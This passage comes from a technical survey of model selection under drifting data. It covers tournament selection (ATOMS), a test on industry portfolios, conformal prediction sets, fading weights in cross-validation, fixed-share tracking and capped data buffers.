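| 0.001 | 32 | 0.073 | 50 | 0.124 |

The kernel model performs best only in the first row, where drift is slow enough for it to use thousands of periods. An operator who ignored the drift and trained the kernel model on 2,000 periods at η = 0.0001 would get an error of 0.21, seven times that of the linear model.

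These window lengths are rough, because the drift term is cruder than it needs to be. Capponi and colleagues also prove a finer bound that separates changes in the inputs from changes in how outcomes depend on them. In this example the inputs never change, and the finer bound replaces kη with roughly (kη)², much as *Beyond Discrepancy* found for linear regression. At η = 0.0001 the best windows then grow to about 370 and 660 periods, and the linear model's lead shrinks from 0.019 to 0.003. The effect keeps the same direction, but the linear model needs drift of order γ⁴ to win.

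An operator doesn't know η or γ and so can't use the bound to choose the class and window directly. Instead, the operator trains every class on every window and enters all the trained models in the tournament. If the ratio of training to validation data is the same in every period, the chosen model satisfies the best combination's three-part bound, up to logarithmic factors. The search adds little to the bound because choosing between trained models involves only a 1/n term and a drift term, and the fitting bound already contains both.

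### Seventeen industry portfolios

Capponi and colleagues tested ATOMS on the daily returns of 17 US industry portfolios, from food to banks, using data from September 1987 to November 2016 and forecasting from January 1990. The 129 inputs include market-wide factors, the returns of 94 portfolios built from company characteristics and the industries' own returns on the previous day. Each month they trained 28 model specifications (random forests and three kinds of penalised linear model, with various settings) on windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 months and on the full record, which gives the 168 candidates. They randomly assigned 80% of each month's trading days to training and the rest to validation, and averaged the results over 20 such splits.

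The competing methods in the table select from the same candidates by average loss over a fixed look-back window or by cross-validation on the last 36 months. The last row is a linear model that switches between two hidden market states. The table reports out-of-sample R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to that of forecasting zero every day. A negative value means that forecasting zero would have been better.

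| Method | 1990–2016 | Gulf War recession | 2001 recession | Financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All months | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Cross-validation | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Two-state model | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

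Over the whole period, ATOMS beat the best fixed window by 14%, which is a reduction of about 0.6% in squared error. The best fixed window was the shortest in the 1990 recession, the middle one in 2001 and the longest in the financial crisis, so the common advice to look back less in a crisis would have failed in two of the three. Capponi and colleagues suggest that crisis data are so volatile that a longer record makes the comparison less noisy, and that the record may include an earlier crisis that resembles the current one more than the calm months just before it do.

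ATOMS came first in all three recessions, but it was clearly ahead only in the first, the Gulf War recession. In 2001 and in the financial crisis, its R² was 0.002 higher than that of the best fixed window. The Gulf War result covers five months, June to October 1990, when the record was only 33 to 37 months long. The 32-month window left out at most five months of that record, but its R² was 0.009, compared with −0.031 for the full record. From July on, the months it left out included the crash of October 1987, and those few extreme days probably explain most of the difference.

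The investment results are similar. The researchers used the forecasts to build a portfolio that balances expected return against risk, and computed each month's Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. ATOMS averaged 0.33 and the best fixed window 0.30. In the three recessions ATOMS scored 0.19, 0.57 and 0.24, compared with 0.17, 0.56 and 0.22 for the best rival in each. With a simpler portfolio, which bought every industry with a positive forecast and bet against the others in equal amounts, ATOMS scored 0.359 and the three fixed windows between 0.351 and 0.354, so its advantage was much smaller. Averaging monthly ratios also leaves out swings from one month to the next.

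Trading costs were almost zero in these calculations, at 0.04% divided by 252 per unit of turnover. ATOMS turned over about 12 units a month, so charging the full 0.04% would cost it about 0.5% a month. The fixed-window rivals would pay more because they traded more than ATOMS did.

Capponi and colleagues report no standard errors for the gains. Averaging over 20 random splits reduces the variation from the choice of split, but there is only one market history, and the 17 industries tend to rise and fall together, so a lead of 0.006 in R² over 27 years could be due to chance.

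The random split also departs from the usual advice to validate on later data than the training data. A model fitted to last month's training days is scored partly on other days from the same month, which gives it an advantage it won't have next month. Even if daily returns were independent, this would be a gap between past and future that no choice of look-back window can detect. The level of the R² also needs some caution, because fifteen of the inputs are monthly figures, including portfolio returns, which the researchers assign to every trading day of the month. Unless they lagged those figures, a forecast for the 3rd would use information from the 31st. Every method had the same inputs, so this would distort the level of the R² more than the comparison between methods.

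Independence between periods is doubtful for returns, but Capponi and colleagues point out that the theorem also covers periods that are independent given some hidden state of the economy, which may itself depend on its past. The theorem also assumes that returns are bounded, and its constant depends on the largest possible return. The largest value of that constant in the data before 1990 was 0.1, but they used 0.001. With 0.1, the margin would be nearly five times the 90th percentile of squared daily returns even on the full record, and the rule would almost always look back as far as it could. They also set δ′ to 0.1, while the theory would require about 0.000000002. Doubling or halving the 0.001 barely changed the results, so the practical rule looks stable, but the guarantee does not apply to it, as in the experiments of Han and colleagues.

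The two-state model is a weak baseline because in June 1990 it had two sets of 129 coefficients to fit on less than three years of data. The fixed windows are a fairer comparison, and against them ATOMS seems to protect against choosing a bad window. Its performance was never far from that of the best window, and nobody could have known in 1990 that the full record would turn out to be the best of the three.

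### Returning a set of models

A tournament produces a single winner even when the top models are almost tied. *Online Conformal Model Selection for Nonstationary Time Series* (Li and Zheng, 2025) proposes reporting the uncertainty instead. After each period, the method returns a *model prediction set* that should contain the next period's best model a chosen share of the time, such as 80%.

The starting point is the model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011. The procedure tests whether the models' past losses are consistent with all of them being equally good. If they are not, it drops the worst model and tests again. The set contains every model when the strictness setting α is zero, and it shrinks as α rises.

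Li and Zheng adjust α after every period with a control rule from conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach coverage guarantees to any forecast. The rule keeps a penalty weight that, for a target of 20% misses, rises by 320 after a miss and falls by 80 after a hit, so four hits cancel one miss. It then chooses the α that minimises the size of the set plus the weight times a penalty for the misses that α would have caused recently. If the weight reaches 2,000, the set includes every model and cannot miss. This keeps the weight within a limited range, so after T periods the share of misses is within 6/T of the target, which is 0.004 after 1,500 periods. The result holds without any assumption about the data, even independence.

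They tested the method on the daily oil temperature of an electricity transformer and on the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, with ten candidate models for each. The share of misses stayed near 20% on both. The original confidence set kept all ten models throughout the VIX test and in the later part of the oil data, which is safe but doesn't help the operator choose a model.

The coverage guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a method that returned all ten models 80% of the time and no models otherwise would also satisfy it. The size of the sets therefore matters as much as the coverage. Li and Zheng emphasise that the smallest set in any 20 consecutive periods usually contained about one model, but the 80% applies to all the sets together. A set of all ten models always includes the best one, so the errors must occur in the smaller sets, which are the ones an operator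 would want to act on.

The "best model" here is also the one with the lowest loss in the next period, which may be a single observation. In one of their simulations, the ten models' losses are independent draws from the same distribution, so each model is equally likely to be the best in the next period. Any set that contains the best model 80% of the time must then include eight models on average. ATOMS would pick one of the ten and have no excess risk, because the expected losses are equal. A bakery that has to settle on one forecast needs the tournament, but a prediction set is more useful to an operator who can run several models side by side, or who wants to know when there is too little evidence to justify a switch.

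The method also requires a lot of computation. Each update took 25.6 seconds on a server with 128 processor cores, mostly because building the confidence set requires resampling the past losses many times. The time rises steeply with the number of candidates, and Li and Zheng used at most ten. The coverage guarantee comes from the control rule, so a faster way of building the sets could replace the resampling without affecting the guarantee.

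## Weighting old scores instead of discarding them

An eight-week look-back window counts a payment that the bank checked seven weeks ago as much as one from yesterday, and ignores one from nine weeks ago. The operator can instead keep all the scores and give older ones less weight. Baranovski analyses this idea for *sliding-window cross-validation*, a common way to choose a recipe for building a model when the data come in time order.

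### Folds and their weights

The operator has T periods of data and will train the final model on the latest h of them. Cross-validation rehearses that step at earlier dates:

1. Train every candidate recipe on h consecutive periods.
2. Score each resulting model on the next v periods. The training and validation stretches together form a *fold*.
3. Move both stretches one period later and repeat, until the validation stretch reaches the newest period.
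4. Average each recipe's scores over all K = T − h − v + 1 folds, pick the recipe with the lowest average, and train it again on the latest h periods.

With ten periods, h = 3 and v = 2, there are six folds. The first trains on periods 1 to 3 and validates on periods 4 and 5. The last trains on periods 6 to 8 and validates on periods 9 and 10.

A plain average counts the oldest fold as much as the newest. If the bakery has five years of monthly data, trains on 12 months at a time and validates on the next month, it has 48 folds, and the validation months are on average 23.5 months older than the newest one. Each additional year of data raises that average age by six months. If drift persists, a longer record therefore makes the average score less relevant to the next month.

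The same thing happens in Baranovski's bound on excess risk, which assumes that distributions u periods apart differ by at most L × u^α. With L = 0.02 and α = 1, the distribution can change completely in 50 periods. Any fold that validates at least 50 periods before the final training window then contributes the maximum to the bound. In a long record, nearly every fold is that old, and the bound exceeds M, the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

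Now give fold k a weight gₖ, where the weights are zero or positive and sum to 1. The operator must fix them before seeing the data. With m recipes and at least N validation items in every fold, the excess risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

g₁d₁ + … + g_K d_K + M‖g‖ √(v/(2N)) × (√ln(3m/δ) + √ln(3/δ)).

Here dₖ covers fold k's drift and the error from training on limited data, and ‖g‖ is the Euclidean norm of the weights, √(g₁² + … + g_K²).

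The drift in dₖ has four parts, because a fold's score and the future risk concern different models on different data. The first is the distance between the fold's validation data and the final training window, and the second is the distance between the fold's training data and the future data. Both grow with the fold's age, so putting more weight on recent folds shrinks them. The other two are the distance between the fold's training and validation data and the distance between the final training window and the future data.

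Putting more weight on recent folds increases the noise. The noise term is proportional to the norm of the weights, which is 1/√K for equal weights and 1 when a single fold has all the weight. Using only the latest of 45 folds therefore makes the noise term 6.7 times as large as weighting them equally. More data per period reduces the noise term but not the drift, so the case for concentrating on recent folds is strongest when each period has many observations.

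### Weights that fade with age

Baranovski tests *geometric weights*. The latest fold has weight 1, the one before it ρ, the one before that ρ², and so on, each divided by the sum of the weights. Setting ρ = 1 weights all folds equally, and ρ = 0 uses only the latest fold. The *half-life rule* sets ρ = 2^(−1/h), where h is the length of the training window, so a fold's weight halves every h periods. It requires no estimate of the drift. The table shows the effect on a record of 45 folds, with h = 5 for the half-life rule.

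| ρ | Norm of the weights | Number of equal folds with the same noise | Average age of a fold (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.87 (half-life rule) | 0.26 | 14 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 45 | 22 |

Fading weights are also easy to maintain for finished models. Once the record is long, the new average is ρ times the old average plus (1 − ρ) times the latest loss, so the operator stores only one number per candidate. Old losses fade gradually, so a score doesn't jump as it can when an old burst leaves a sliding window.

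Under steady drift, fading weights are no better than a window with the same noise, because the average age of the data is the same and so is the error from stale data. The two methods differ after an abrupt change. In the bank's example, filter A was better by 0.04 for a long time, and B has been better by 0.04 for the past eight weeks. The table gives the chance that the bank wrongly picks A.

| Half-life | Chance of A with fading weights | Window with the same noise | Chance of A with that window |
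|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 4.6% | 6 weeks | 2.5% |
| 4 weeks | 8.7% | 12 weeks | 18% |
| 8 weeks | 50% | 23 weeks | 88% |

A window works better if it is no longer than the time since the change. If the window is longer than that, fading weights work better. Without noise, fading weights select the right filter after one half-life, while the equivalent window takes about 44% longer.

Economic forecasters have long discounted old scores in this way. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection*, note that the result depends strongly on the discount factor. At 0.7, the twelfth most recent score has about 2% of the latest one's weight, and at 0.9 it has 31%. They use the data to choose the factor by treating each possible value as a candidate and discounting the candidates' past scores in turn. Each such step adds a layer, and the discount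 factor in the last layer still has to be set some other way. Their method beat its competitors on exchange rates with 32 to 2,048 forecasts per period, but a test on US inflation with only four models showed its limits.

Even without drift, recent scores can deserve more weight when the training set grows from fold to fold, because the later models resemble the final one more closely. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) describes weighting the i-th score in proportion to i^ξ. Accuracy in choosing the better model often improves most as ξ goes from 0 to 1, and changes little between 1 and 3. This reason for weighting doesn't apply to sliding windows, because every fold trains on the same number of periods.

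### A simulation with lasting drift

Baranovski simulated a record in which the most useful input changes slowly. Each of four recipes fits a straight line to one of four inputs. The fourth input is the most useful in the latest ten periods, the third from 10 to 30 periods back, the second from 30 to 50, and the first before that. Every period has ten observations, and each recipe trains on five periods and validates on one.

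On a record of ten periods, using the latest fold alone gave an excess risk of 0.066, compared with 0.023 for equal weights, because ten observations are too few to rank the recipes reliably. As the record grew, equal weighting led to picking the first input, which is the worst choice for the future. The excess risk stayed flat both with ρ = 0.8 and with the latest fold alone, but was about three times as high with the latest fold alone. At 160 periods, the best values of ρ were 0.7 to 0.8, and using ρ = 0.9 still led to picking the third input a third of the time.

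This simulation favours recency by design, since a longer record only adds data that are further from the present.

### Wages and flight delays

Real records can favour either extreme. Baranovski uses two, and the first is the Current Population Survey, a US household survey, for the earnings years 1975 to 2025. Five recipes each predict the logarithm of a full-time worker's hourly wage from one characteristic, such as education, sex or age. Sex was the best single predictor through 1982, and education has been the best since 1983.

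With 2,000 workers a year, the rule that used only the latest fold was the first to follow the change. Its main loss came in 1983, when every fold still validated on a year that favoured sex over education. The half-life rule took until 1988 to follow, and equal weights took until 1990. With five years of training data, only the three folds that validated on 1980, 1981 and 1982 favoured sex. But education's lead in 1983 was only 0.005, against a risk of about 0.28, and it evidently took years to outweigh those three folds. A record with more years before the change would probably have delayed equal weights even longer.

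With 100 or fewer workers a year, the latest fold was the worst choice, with three to four times the excess risk of the half-life rule. With so few workers, a single validation year was too noisy to rank the recipes.

The length of the training window also mattered. With 50 workers a year, equal weights did 0.0083 worse than the best ρ when recipes trained on one year, but only 0.0003 worse when they trained on ten. This is partly because the first fold with ten training years validates on 1985, after the change, so there are no scores from before the change.

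The bound can't predict losses of this size, because L and α are unknown and its noise terms alone are about 200 times the observed excess risk. But as the number of workers per year grows, the weights that minimise the bound move towards recent folds, as the best weights did in the data.

The second record covers US domestic flights from 2010 to 2025. Five recipes each predict a flight's arrival delay from one variable: departure hour, carrier, origin, destination or day of the week. Departure hour was the best predictor in 137 of 186 months. In the other 49, the best recipe beat it by a median of only 3.3 squared minutes, while departure hour led by up to 88 in summer. Of the 21 periods in which another recipe was ahead, 18 lasted one or two months.

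Here the newest month is a poor guide to the next. With 2,000 flights a month, equal weights picked departure hour every time. Choosing by the latest fold switched to whichever recipe had just led, and did worse than equal weights in every calendar month from December to June. It did better only in September and October, when departure hour's summer lead ends.

The figures suggest that both these passing leads and noise contribute to the loss. Baranovski attributes it only to the leads, because the latest fold still loses when the scores use every flight of the month. But the latest fold's excess risk exceeded that of equal weights by 5.6 with 250 flights a month, 1.1 with 2,000, and 0.35 with all flights, so noise accounts for about two-thirds of the loss at 2,000 flights.

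With 100 or fewer flights a month, no weighting worked well. Each fold trained on at most 500 flights, too few for recipes that estimate a separate average for each of 19 to 31 groups, such as departure hours or airports. The day-of-week recipe, which has seven groups, scored best although it was not the best choice with enough data. All the folds shared this error, so reweighting them couldn't correct it.

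The half-life rule was never the worst of the three options on either record, so it is a sensible default. But on flight delays with 250 flights a month, its excess risk was 2.4 times that of the best ρ. The two records also don't show which situation is more common, because Baranovski chose the second specifically to test changes that don't last.

Some older evidence from economics favours nearly equal weights. In *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, Stock and Watson (2004) combined forecasts based on up to 73 predictors per country, over 1959 to 1999. The individual predictors were unstable over time, yet the combinations that did best, such as the plain average, were the least sensitive to recent performance.

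### Weights on the training data

Operators can also weight old data when they train a model. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) splits the excess risk of such a model into a learning error and a drift error. The learning error depends on the *effective sample size*, 1/‖g‖², which is the "equal folds" column of the table above computed for observations instead of folds. The drift error depends on how far the best predictor for the weighted past is from the best predictor for the next period.

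For squared loss, the drift error grows with the square of that distance, so a little old data does almost no harm. Suppose the relation between inputs and outcomes changed by Δ exactly 100 observations ago, and the operator trains on the latest s observations. With constants simplified, the bound is

c/s + Δ²(1 − 100/s)²,

where c measures the complexity of the model. Just beyond s = 100, the first term falls in proportion to the added data, while the second rises only with its square. The best window therefore always includes some data from before the change. With c = 5 and Δ = 0.5, it has 111 observations and lowers the bound by 5%. With Δ = 0.2, it has 267 observations and lowers the bound by 31%.

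*Beyond Discrepancy*, by the same two researchers, shows that old data keep their full value for training when the noise or the mix of inputs changes, provided that a linear model captures the true relation between inputs and outputs and that relation stays fixed. Measures based on the worst-case change in risk would still lead a learner to discard the old data.

The same change can mislead someone choosing between finished models. A model that captures how sales depend on the weather can learn from both dry and wet years. But scores from dry years favour the bakery's forecaster C over D, even though D is the better choice once rain is frequent.

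*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* models drift by treating each period's distribution as a randomly disturbed version of one common distribution, and derives training weights from that model. Equal weights are best when sampling noise dominates. When the disturbances dominate, the best weights can favour the latest period or fade exponentially with age, depending on how the disturbances persist.

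The estimated weights beat pooling and a ten-week window at forecasting the next day's volatility for 15 stock-market indices, with the model refitted every week. They did no better than ordinary exponential weights, which they closely resembled. On the Yearbook portraits, retraining the last layers of existing models with chosen weights raised accuracy for 10 of 11 methods, by up to 5.6 points. The comparison didn't include models retrained with equal weights, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the weights.

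### When old conditions return

Fading weights assume that older data are less like the future, which is wrong when earlier conditions return. *Recall or Relearn* (2026) tested a model that predicts from a limited memory of labelled examples and drops the oldest first. In three artificial data streams, its accuracy over the five batches after an old pattern returned was between 0.17 and 0.51. Accuracy was at least 0.99 when the memory held the old examples of that pattern. Clearing the memory at the change also restored accuracy in this test, because the patterns could be relearned from two batches. Keeping old data matters more for patterns that take many examples to learn.

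Matching by calendar month is the simplest way to find relevant old data, but it failed on the flight record. Baranovski gave all the weight to folds that validated in the same calendar month as the target. Without sampling noise, the excess risk was 1.20, compared with 1.22 for equal weights. With 250 flights a month, the excess risk rose to 3.84, because this method uses only one fold in twelve. When a recipe other than departure hour led in a given month, it led again in the same month a year later only 12% of the time.

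Baranovski also argues that an old fold helps only if the recent training window shares its conditions, because the bound penalizes the distance between the two. This is too strict when the whole cycle repeats. If the bakery's years were identical, the fold that trained on last July to November and validated on last December would match this December's choice exactly, so its score would be a good guide even though neither autumn resembles December.

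Another way is to weight past periods by how closely they resemble the present. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* does this to predict New York taxi trip times in late December 2022 from the Decembers of 2019, 2020 and 2021. It sets the weights by finding the mixture of past Novembers that best matches travel speeds in November 2022. December 2020, during the pandemic, usually got no weight, and 2019 got slightly more than 2021. Across 100 random samples, these weights gave better predictions than pooling all three years or using 2021 alone, although every sample came from the same few Decembers.

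Without such a clue, the operator has to recognise returning conditions from the data. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, study an average that jumps S times among M recurring values over T steps. The total estimation error is of order √(ST) for a learner that starts afresh after every jump, and √(MT) for one that pools all the data from each value. With 100 jumps among four values, pooling cuts the error by a factor of five.

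Their algorithm splits the record into blocks wherever it detects a jump, and reuses old blocks whose averages are close to the current one. Some jumps go undetected, so a block can contain data from the wrong value, and repeated reuse would keep adding the same error. The algorithm therefore stops using a block once it has influenced enough predictions. It achieves the pooled rate, up to logarithmic factors, as long as the number of jumps is at most of order √T, and no method can achieve that rate with many more jumps. The algorithm also beat an exponentially fading average on existing recordings from an electronic nose, a type of gas sensor. The recordings cover three concentrations of a chemical, and the researchers replayed them in random order.

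Gafni and colleagues estimate an average and don't choose between models, but the performance difference between two models is also an average that may return to earlier values. Reusing old scores this way would help the bank less than the factor of five suggests. If the difference keeps switching between −0.04 and +0.04, recognising which condition has returned is the same task as deciding which filter is better, so the old blocks add almost nothing. They would help if the filters were nearly tied in one condition and one was much better in the other. A few weeks of scores could then identify the near-tie, and the pooled scores from earlier near-ties would show which filter is slightly ahead.

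## Following the best model over a long run with limited memory

A bank that runs its fraud filters for ten years chooses a model hundreds of times, and it cares about how well those choices perform overall. One measure is *dynamic regret*, which adds up, over all n steps, the risk of the model in use minus the risk of the best model at that step. It is a stricter standard than ordinary regret because the benchmark may change at every step.

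### Restarting at fixed intervals

The simplest way to follow a changing best model is to discard all past losses at fixed intervals. The operator divides the run into blocks of b steps and, before each step, draws a model by exponential weights, with probability proportional to exp(−η × its total loss since the block began). In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013), Besbes, Gur and Zeevi analyse a general version, which restarts any learner that has a guarantee against a fixed benchmark.

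The extra loss has two parts, and the first comes from learning which model is best in each block. With η = √(8 ln m / b), exponential weights lose at most √(b ln m / 2) more in a block than the block's best single model. There are n/b blocks, so this part adds up to at most n√(ln m / (2b)) over the run.

The best model can also change within a block. At each step, take the largest change in any model's risk, and let V be the sum of these changes over the run. If the changes within one block add up to v, the model that was best at the start gets worse by at most v, and its rivals improve by at most v. It is therefore never more than 2v behind the best, which costs at most 2bv in that block and 2bV over the run. Altogether,

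dynamic regret ≤ n√(ln m / (2b)) + 2bV.

The table gives the two parts for a million steps, ten models and V = 2.

| Block length | Learning | Drift | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 107,300 | 400 | 0.108 |
| 1,000 | 33,900 | 4,000 | 0.038 |
| 2,620 | 21,000 | 10,500 | 0.031 |
| 10,000 | 10,700 | 40,000 | 0.051 |
| 100,000 | 3,400 | 400,000 | 0.403 |

The total is smallest when b = (n√(ln m / 2) / (4V))^(2/3), where it is about 1.9 × n^(2/3) (V ln m)^(1/3). Dividing by n gives an average of about 1.9 × (V ln m / n)^(1/3) per step. Since V/n is the average drift per step, this average follows the same cube-root law as the error of a single choice.

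If V grows in proportion to n, the learner's extra loss per step does not shrink, and Besbes, Gur and Zeevi prove that no method can avoid this. For example, suppose a coin toss at every step decides which of two models has a loss of 0 and which has a loss of 1. The learner's loss then averages 0.5 per step, while the changing benchmark's loss is always 0.

The bound is too loose to help the bank. Suppose its two filters swap ranks ten times in ten years, so V is 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 over 52,000 payments. The best block is about 715 payments, or seven weeks, and the bound is 0.033 per payment. But the bank would lose only 0.02 per payment if it never switched filters. With an eight-week sliding window, it would lose roughly 0.004, mostly in the four or so weeks it takes to notice each change.

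### Fixed share

Choosing b requires estimating V. Overestimating V by a factor of eight makes the blocks a quarter of the best length and raises the bound by about 42%. Underestimating it by the same factor raises the bound by 67%.

*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) removed the blocks. Its *fixed share* rule updates the weights as before, but after each step it takes a small fraction α of the total weight and spreads it over all the models. A model that has done badly for years therefore keeps enough weight to recover quickly.

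Suppose the bank updates its weights weekly with η = 0.1 per error, and filter A makes four fewer errors a week than B for a year. With plain exponential weights, A ends the year with about a billion times B's weight. If B then becomes the better filter by the same margin, B needs another year to catch up. With fixed share and α = 0.01, B's share of the weight never falls below about 1.5%, and it rises above one half ten weeks after the change. While A remains better, using B 1.5% of the time adds 0.0006 errors per payment.

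The guarantee comes from treating every possible sequence of models as a candidate in its own right. There are far too many sequences to list, but fixed share gives each model exactly the combined weight of all the sequences that currently use it, so one number per model is enough. A sequence with s switches starts with a weight whose negative logarithm is

C = ln m + s ln(m/α) + (n − 1 − s) ln(1/(1 − α)),

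or slightly less. The learner's total loss exceeds that of the sequence by at most C/η + ηn/8, which is √(nC/2) for the best η.

With a million steps, ten models, four switches and α = 1/n, the bound for fixed share is about 5,800. Setting α to match a known number of switches would lower it by only 2%. The restart bound for four jumps of 0.5 each, which also make V = 2, is 31,400. If V = 2 comes from slow drift instead, the restart bound is the smaller of the two. Fixed share then has to compete with a sequence that switches about 220 times, and its bound is about 54,000 because every switch adds a logarithm of n.

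The best η in the slow case is also six times the best η for four jumps, so the operator still needs to know roughly how often the best model changes. The operator doesn't need to know this for squared error on outcomes between 0 and 1, if they predict with the weighted average of the models' forecasts. A fixed η of ½ then works for any number of switches, the second term drops out, and the extra loss is at most C/η. For the four switches above, that is about 136 over the million steps.

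### Learners on intervals of doubling length

An operator who doesn't know the pace of change can run learners suited to every pace at once. Hazan and Seshadhri observe in *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Optimization* that an ordinary learner in a changing environment converges to an average of the locally best solutions. They convert ordinary learners into ones that do well on every stretch of the run, with an overhead that grows only as a power of log n.

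In *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015), Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz use a regular layout:

1. For each length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, cut the run into consecutive intervals of that length.
2. Start a fresh learner at the beginning of every interval and stop it at the end. Set its η for that length.
3. At each step, give every active learner a weight that depends on how well it has done since it started, draw one, and use the model it picks.

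A run of a million steps needs 20 lengths, so 20 learners are active at a time. With ten models, the learners keep 200 running totals, plus one weight per learner.

This layout works because any stretch can be split exactly into a few of the intervals. For example, steps 5 to 20 split into 5, 6–7, 8–15, 16–19 and 20. The lengths first grow and then shrink by factors of two or more, so their square roots add up to at most a constant times the square root of the whole stretch's length. Over any stretch of L steps, the extra loss compared with the best single model for that stretch is therefore of order √L, times logarithmic factors.

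The dependence on L is important. According to *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (2026), the first general guarantees of this kind did not scale with the length of the interval. For a million steps, a bound of √n is 1,000 for every interval, which is no help on an interval of 500 steps.

A regret guarantee for every stretch of the run also gives a guarantee against a changing benchmark. For any block length b, the regret against that benchmark is at most the sum of the guarantees for each block plus 2bV for drift. The operator does not have to choose b, so this bound holds for the best b, and the learner matches the tuned restart scheme up to logarithmic factors. *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* (2017) derives this kind of link for general online optimisation.

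The link between interval regret and dynamic regret is weaker when the choice is a point in a continuous space, such as a model's parameters, and the bound depends on how far the best point moves. In *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) construct cases in which an algorithm has the best possible guarantee on every interval but not the best possible dynamic regret. They fix this by running the interval learner over an enlarged ball around the allowed region, with a modified loss. The block argument above does not need this fix for m finished models with drift measured by V.

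### What the operator has to store

These learners need only running totals. The adaptive rolling window needs a few sums for each period, and the operator must keep one of them, the sum of squared loss differences, separately for every pair of models. For all the pairs in Capponi and colleagues' test, a full record of 350 months would contain about five million of these pairwise sums and take up 40 megabytes, which is a small amount of memory.

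These summaries can be added together across neighbouring periods, so a longer stream with shorter periods can use a doubling grid. The operator keeps at most two summaries of each size and merges the two oldest whenever a third appears. After 1,000 weeks there are 15 summaries, and the available windows are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 40, 72, 104, 168, 232, 360, 488, 744 and 1,000 weeks. Some window is always within a factor of about 1.4 of the ideal length, and under steady drift, using it instead of the ideal window raises the error by roughly 3%.

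Wang, Xu and Yu (2026), in *Online Learning for Autoregressive Multilayer Stochastic Block Models under Stationarity and Non-Stationarity*, use nested windows with similar memory savings to track networks such as trade between countries. For each possible link they store only how often it formed, how often it dissolved and how long it was active, and they keep the longest window that remains stable.

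An operator can't use summaries to score a model that didn't exist when the summaries were made. The bank can score a new filter on last year's payments only if it kept their inputs and outcomes and did not train the filter on them. If it sets aside 20 of the 100 checked payments each week, eight weeks of these give a standard error of about 0.04, which is as large as the difference between its filters. A year's worth lowers the standard error to about 0.016.

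Law or company policy may also limit how long raw data can be kept. *Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding Window Model* (Braverman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples limits of three months for user information at Apple, 30 days for ChatGPT conversations and nine months for browsing data at Google. Under a three-month limit, a new filter and an old one have scores on the same payments for only 13 weeks, however long the old one's record is.

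### Buffers with a cap

An operator who keeps raw examples has to decide how many to keep. Suppose a store holds 1,000 examples when conditions change. If the operator never deletes anything, half of the store is stale after 1,000 new examples, and a tenth is stale after 9,000. If the store is capped at 1,000 and each new example replaces the oldest, no stale examples remain after 1,000 new ones. But the cap also limits precision, since no estimate can use more than 1,000 examples.

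Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management*, work out this tradeoff for radio links. A transmitter has to predict a level that interference will stay below 99% of the time, so that it can send each message with enough redundancy. The predictor sorts past observations into 15 groups by the interference at the time, and estimates the next level within each group. The squared error is roughly

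(stale share)² × (change in the true value)² + c / (examples held),

where c depends on the noise. A small buffer lowers the first term quickly but leaves a permanent floor in the second.

The simulations compared three ways to treat old observations after a detected change, all of which redraw the boundaries between the groups. "Coverage" is the share of time that interference stayed below the predicted level. The loss penalises underprediction 99 times as heavily as overprediction.

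| Change | Measure | Discard old data | Keep latest 1,000 per group | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New transmitters join | coverage | 0.975 | 0.986 | 0.981 |
| | loss | 0.059 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| Interference rises gradually | coverage | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.964 |
| | loss | 0.148 | 0.080 | 0.084 |
| Transmitters leave | coverage | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.992 |
| | loss | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

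Discarding the old data was clearly the worst policy, because estimating rare, high interference takes many examples. The cap made little difference to the loss, so its main benefit is that it limits storage to 15,000 observations for the 15 groups. When interference fell, the uncapped store had higher coverage, because its old, high readings kept the predictions cautious.

For the bank, a single capped buffer is a sliding window that counts payments instead of weeks. But if the bank keeps a separate buffer for each kind of payment and gives them all the same cap, the rarest kinds have the oldest data. If only five foreign payments a week reach the investigators, a buffer of 1,000 foreign payments goes back almost four years, and after a change in fraud methods it takes just as long to replace the old payments.

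### Reusing old blocks

If earlier conditions return, the stored blocks become useful again. Gafni and colleagues use an algorithm that pools old blocks resembling the current one, but they limit reuse by giving each block a budget. Each time a block contributes to an estimate based on W observations, it uses up 1/W of its budget, and the algorithm stops using the block when the budget runs out. This limits the total damage from any one block's error. They construct a case in which, without the limit, the total error over T steps is of order T^(5/8), apart from a logarithmic factor, compared with √T for perfect reuse. For a million steps, that is about 5,600 against 1,000, ignoring constants.

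In simulations with four recurring values, the proposed method's error grew like T^0.54. The error grew like T^0.73 for a learner that restarted after every detected change, and like T^0.49 for one that was told which value was current.

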